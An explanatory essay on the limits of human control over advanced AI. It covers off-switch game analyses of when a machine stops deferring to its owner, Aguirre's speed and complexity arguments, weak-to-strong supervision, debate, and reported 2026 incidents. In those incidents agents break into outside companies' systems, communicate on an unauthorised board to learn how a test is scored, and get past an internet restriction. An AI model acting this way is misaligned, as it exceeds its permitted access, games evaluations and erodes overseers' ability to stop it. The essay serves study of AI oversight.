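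A group can also restrain a member who is stronger than any of the others. In many hunter-gatherer bands, people mocked a man who tried to give orders, then ignored him, and sometimes drove him out or killed him. A shared rule against bullies let them act together. Ten people were also stronger than even the best fighter, and he had to sleep. A coalition of people would have neither advantage over a system that never slept and was far more capable than all of them together. They might also find it hard to plan in secret if the system ran their telephones.

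Voters control ministers who know far more than they do about public finance. They can do so because opposition politicians understand the budget well enough to find mistakes, and gain by pointing them out. Most bad budgets also do their damage slowly enough for voters to react at the next election. Rival AI systems could do the opposition's job if they were about as capable as the system they criticised. If two independent advisers each mislead people 10% of the time, both do so at once only 1% of the time. But copies of the same model share faults, so they are not independent.

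In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton said that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, and proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct. A baby's cries influence what its mother does, but it doesn't control her in the strict sense, because it can't replace her or correct her if she feeds it the wrong thing. It is safe because she wants it to be well. A shared motive like this can protect the weaker party however large the gap in ability becomes, but nobody knows how to give one to a machine reliably. People do have an advantage that babies lack, since, as Carlsmith points out, they can control many aspects of how they build AI systems and how much power they give them.

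### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses Russell's remedy, a helpful machine that is unsure what its owner wants, as a game between the machine and a person. The machine can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Its options are then worth, on average:

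- acting immediately: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- proposing the plan and waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the owner knows what she wants and will stop the plan if it is bad. If U is the plan's value to her and E stands for an average over what the machine thinks possible, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

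If the owner always chooses correctly, the machine never expects to lose by waiting for her to decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to receiving free information, which can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off. The machine treats the owner's pressing the switch as evidence that its plan is bad. If she pressed it at random, the machine would learn nothing from her choice and would have no reason to wait for it.

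The result fails if the machine is certain of the plan's value and the owner might make a mistake. A machine that is sure the plan is worth +10 expects 10 whether it acts without asking or asks an owner who never makes mistakes. If the owner might refuse by mistake, the machine expects less than 10 from asking, so it acts without asking. It will do this even if it is wrong about the plan's value.

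Even a machine with some doubt may stop asking its owner if the owner makes enough mistakes. The table shows when this happens for a plan worth either +10 or −20, assuming the owner is equally likely to choose wrongly in either case.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect owner | Owner's error rate above which asking no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
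| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the first row, a machine with a very unreliable owner would switch itself off. In the other two, it would go ahead without her. A machine that quickly learns what people want will therefore tolerate fewer and fewer human mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. A much more capable machine might see adults the same way, and it might be right about many of their decisions. People would still want the switch in case the machine was wrong about itself.

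Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, while *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human error. It also lists other ways to stop a machine from resisting shutdown, such as preventing it from learning that anyone might switch it off, or making it prefer being off. The first would be hard with a model trained on text about off switches, and the second might lead a machine to misbehave so that somebody would switch it off.

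### When the machine knows more

Another difficulty arises even if the owner never makes a mistake. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the owner and the machine want the same thing, but each knows something the other doesn't. In one example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the owner knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0. The table gives the value of running it.

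| Operating system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the owner's best policy is to refuse when she has the old system and agree when she has the new one, which is worth 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass an owner who makes no mistakes and whose aims it shares.

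If the assistant could tell the owner which code it had, which would take only one word, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. But a much smarter system might have reasons that its owner could not follow in a lifetime. Garber and colleagues show that if the machine already knows everything the person knows, it loses nothing by never asking. Giving the person more information or allowing limited communication can also backfire, by making it optimal for the machine to ask less often.

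All these versions of the game assume the machine is already trying to do what is good for its owner. They explain why such a machine might accept correction, but developers would first have to give it that aim.

### The chief executive who lives too slowly

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, thinks control would fail even then. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He then imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff get 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, calls the analogy "quite persuasive". In his account, well-meaning staff find ways round an executive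 who is rarely available, until the company mostly runs itself.

The speed in the example is plausible. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though it may have to wait for the physical world to respond. Because of that wait, people would have much more time to react to a new factory than to a new plan.

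Aguirre's other argument is about complexity. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's rules required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern could hardly direct it. He bases this argument partly on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from the theory of control. Suppose 1,000 things can go wrong, and any given response leads to a different result for each of them. A person with ten responses can't reduce the number of possible results below 100, however well she chooses.

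But switching a machine off can give the same safe result whatever has gone wrong, just as a fuse protects a house full of complicated appliances with only one response. Ashby's law therefore doesn't rule out control by an off switch as long as stopping the machine is safe. The law would become a serious obstacle if hospitals and power stations depended on the machine, because stopping it could then do different kinds of harm in different places.

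The Swedish research institute RISE also argues that control can't mean access to every detail and requires only signals good enough to act on. It describes a group of AI agents that worked for two weeks on a large piece of software with little human involvement. The agents went round in circles when they had to validate every intermediate result perfectly, and made progress only once they could leave some things imperfect. Checking everything thus slows the work even when machines do the checking. But a few signals are enough only if the system can't make them look good while it does something else, a risk that doesn't arise with a simple control such as an electrical fuse.

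In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speed hardly matters for most tasks. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the overall system. They acknowledge that a person who had to approve every action would end up approving actions without really checking them. They suggest periodic audits, alarms that alert a person when something unusual happens, and designs that make actions reversible.

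A slow chief executive could use the same approach. If the company made 10,000 decisions a day and only five were irreversible, she could make those five herself and leave the rest to her staff. But whoever sorted the decisions would have a lot of power, and competitors without such a rule might move faster. Aguirre's argument is weaker where companies or armies can safely wait, so it doesn't establish that speed and complexity defeat every kind of oversight.

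*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues more generally that people can't fully control advanced AI. That may be true, but nobody fully controls a child, a company or an army either, and people need only enough control to prevent the worst outcomes. Aguirre himself leaves open a narrow route, in which developers prove mathematically that a system has certain safety properties and expand its abilities gradually. He thinks this would require companies to reverse nearly all their current priorities.

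### Can weak overseers work in a chain?

AI companies hope to use each generation of AI to help supervise the next. Aguirre replies with his fern analogy again. The fern persuades a six-year-old to look after it, the six-year-old writes instructions for a seven-year-old, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step might seem to work, but the company will do what the fern wants only to the extent that its managers happen to care about ferns.

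Small losses add up along a chain of overseers. If each step preserves 95% of the original intention, ten steps preserve about 60%. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) adds that hidden information and conflicting goals can arise when one language model directs another, as they can when a person directs a model. The chain might still work if each overseer could notice and repair the previous one's errors.

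For the same reason, a clever AI might hesitate to build a more powerful successor. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that the AI would have its own control problem, because the successor could take its resources. Under the paper's assumptions, the AI would therefore not switch on a successor that accumulates power. This is somewhat reassuring only if the AI foresees the danger and can decide whether to build the successor. At present, companies make that decision, and the current model helps build the next one.

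Researchers have tested parts of this idea. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, some of them wrongly, and trained the far more capable GPT-4 on the labels. If the student had simply copied its teacher, it would have learned the mistakes too. They measured how much of the gap between the two it made up:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

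If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 75% but would have scored 90% with correct labels, the student has made up half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training method reinforced its own confident answers. It made up much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to what companies need.

The experiment shows that a weak teacher can bring out abilities that a strong student already has. GPT-4 had learned a lot about language before it was trained on the teacher's labels, and it had no reason to hide its abilities. A system trying to mislead its teacher would be a much harder case.

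In another method, called debate, two copies of a strong model argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Researchers hope it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. In a 2024 experiment by researchers at University College London and elsewhere, the debaters had read a long story that the judges had not. After the debate, AI judges answered 76% of questions correctly, compared with 48% without help. Human judges got 88% right, up from 60%.

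These judges mainly lacked the text, and the debaters could supply it by quoting the story. Google DeepMind researchers tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year. Debate worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge had not seen the text, but not consistently when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic questions. A judge's lesser ability is thus harder to make up for than missing information, and a superintelligence would have the advantage in both ability and information.

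In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated how well chains of overseers would do in four simple games. With a capability gap of 400 points on a scale like chess ratings, the estimated chance of success was 52% in debate, 14% in Mafia (a game of finding hidden enemies), 10% in finding a deliberate flaw in computer code, and 9% in a simulated struggle for control. Real oversight is not a game with fixed rules, and people could give the overseer extra advantages. But the estimates fell further for stronger systems, so we can't assume that a method that works today will keep working.

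### What people noticed in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. METR later reported that the agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

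OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended, which would be nearly a year for a system working at 50 times human speed. The people running the test also learned of the attack after its victim had announced it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that legal requirements for "human oversight" may rest on vague ideas of what oversight and control are. In this case people had a kind of oversight, because they could reconstruct what the agents had done, but they were well short of control, because they had not stopped the attack in time.

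On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In *Who May Command?*, a commentary on July's disclosures, Nguyen (2026) says the immediate causes appear to have been failures of configuration and containment. Better-built tests might have prevented the incidents, so they are weaker evidence that the agents were too clever for their developers. But people will also misconfigure the systems that contain more capable agents, and those agents may be better at finding the mistakes.

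Both companies then slowed down. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and within days announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

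These pauses are good evidence that people could still stop AI systems in 2026. People owned the computers and could do without the models for a few weeks, and the agents made no known attempt to prevent the pauses. These conditions may not last. The September incident also came only about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so being able to pause did not mean the company had fixed the problem.

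Known incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only those somebody noticed. An agent capable enough to leave no trace would not be counted, so a month with few known incidents could mean that control had improved or that agents had become better at avoiding detection.
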